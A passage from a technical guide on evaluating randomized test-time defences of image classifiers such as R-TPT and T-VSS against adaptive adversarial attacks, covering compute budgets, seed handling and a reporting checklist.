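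The implementation can affect an attack's running time more than these counts do. R-TPT handles images one at a time. At the speed Kim and Um measured for it, the 1,000 defended predictions in a 100-step attack with ten draws per step would take nearly two hours per image, not including the time to compute the attacker's gradients. An evaluator may have to rewrite the defence to process views and images in large batches.

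The evaluator can also save compute without weakening the main test by choosing the numbers of steps and draws on 100 images, then running the chosen attack on 1,000. The standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points with 100 images and 1.6 with 1,000. The same 64,000 passes also allow 1,000 steps with one draw each, which may work better when each draw already averages 63 random views. Jang and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 with one draw per step and brought accuracy close to zero, apparently with about 6,400 pairs of passes per image.

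Versions of the defence with fewer views are useful for developing the attack. T-VSS with eight views did about as well as R-TPT with 64 against attacks that don't account for the defence, and attacking an eight-view version takes an eighth as much compute as attacking a 64-view one. The final test still needs the full number of views, because the seed matters more when there are fewer views.

### Reporting checklist

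- The attacker's budget, knowledge of the weights and the random draws, number of attempts, and control over other images in the batch.
- Clean accuracy, and the accuracy of the same network without the defence under a direct attack.
- Shared-seed accuracy, with a list of every random draw that the evaluator fixed.
- Fresh-seed accuracy, with the loss, step size, number of steps, draws per step and restarts.
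- Curves showing how accuracy changes with more steps, more draws and a larger budget.
- The treatment of each selection, threshold and adaptation step on the backward pass.
- Results of transfer attacks, and the worst case for each image over all attacks.
- The number of draws for choosing a perturbation, and the number of new draws for the final score.
- Code that runs the complete defence and the attack, including the lines that set or reset the seed.
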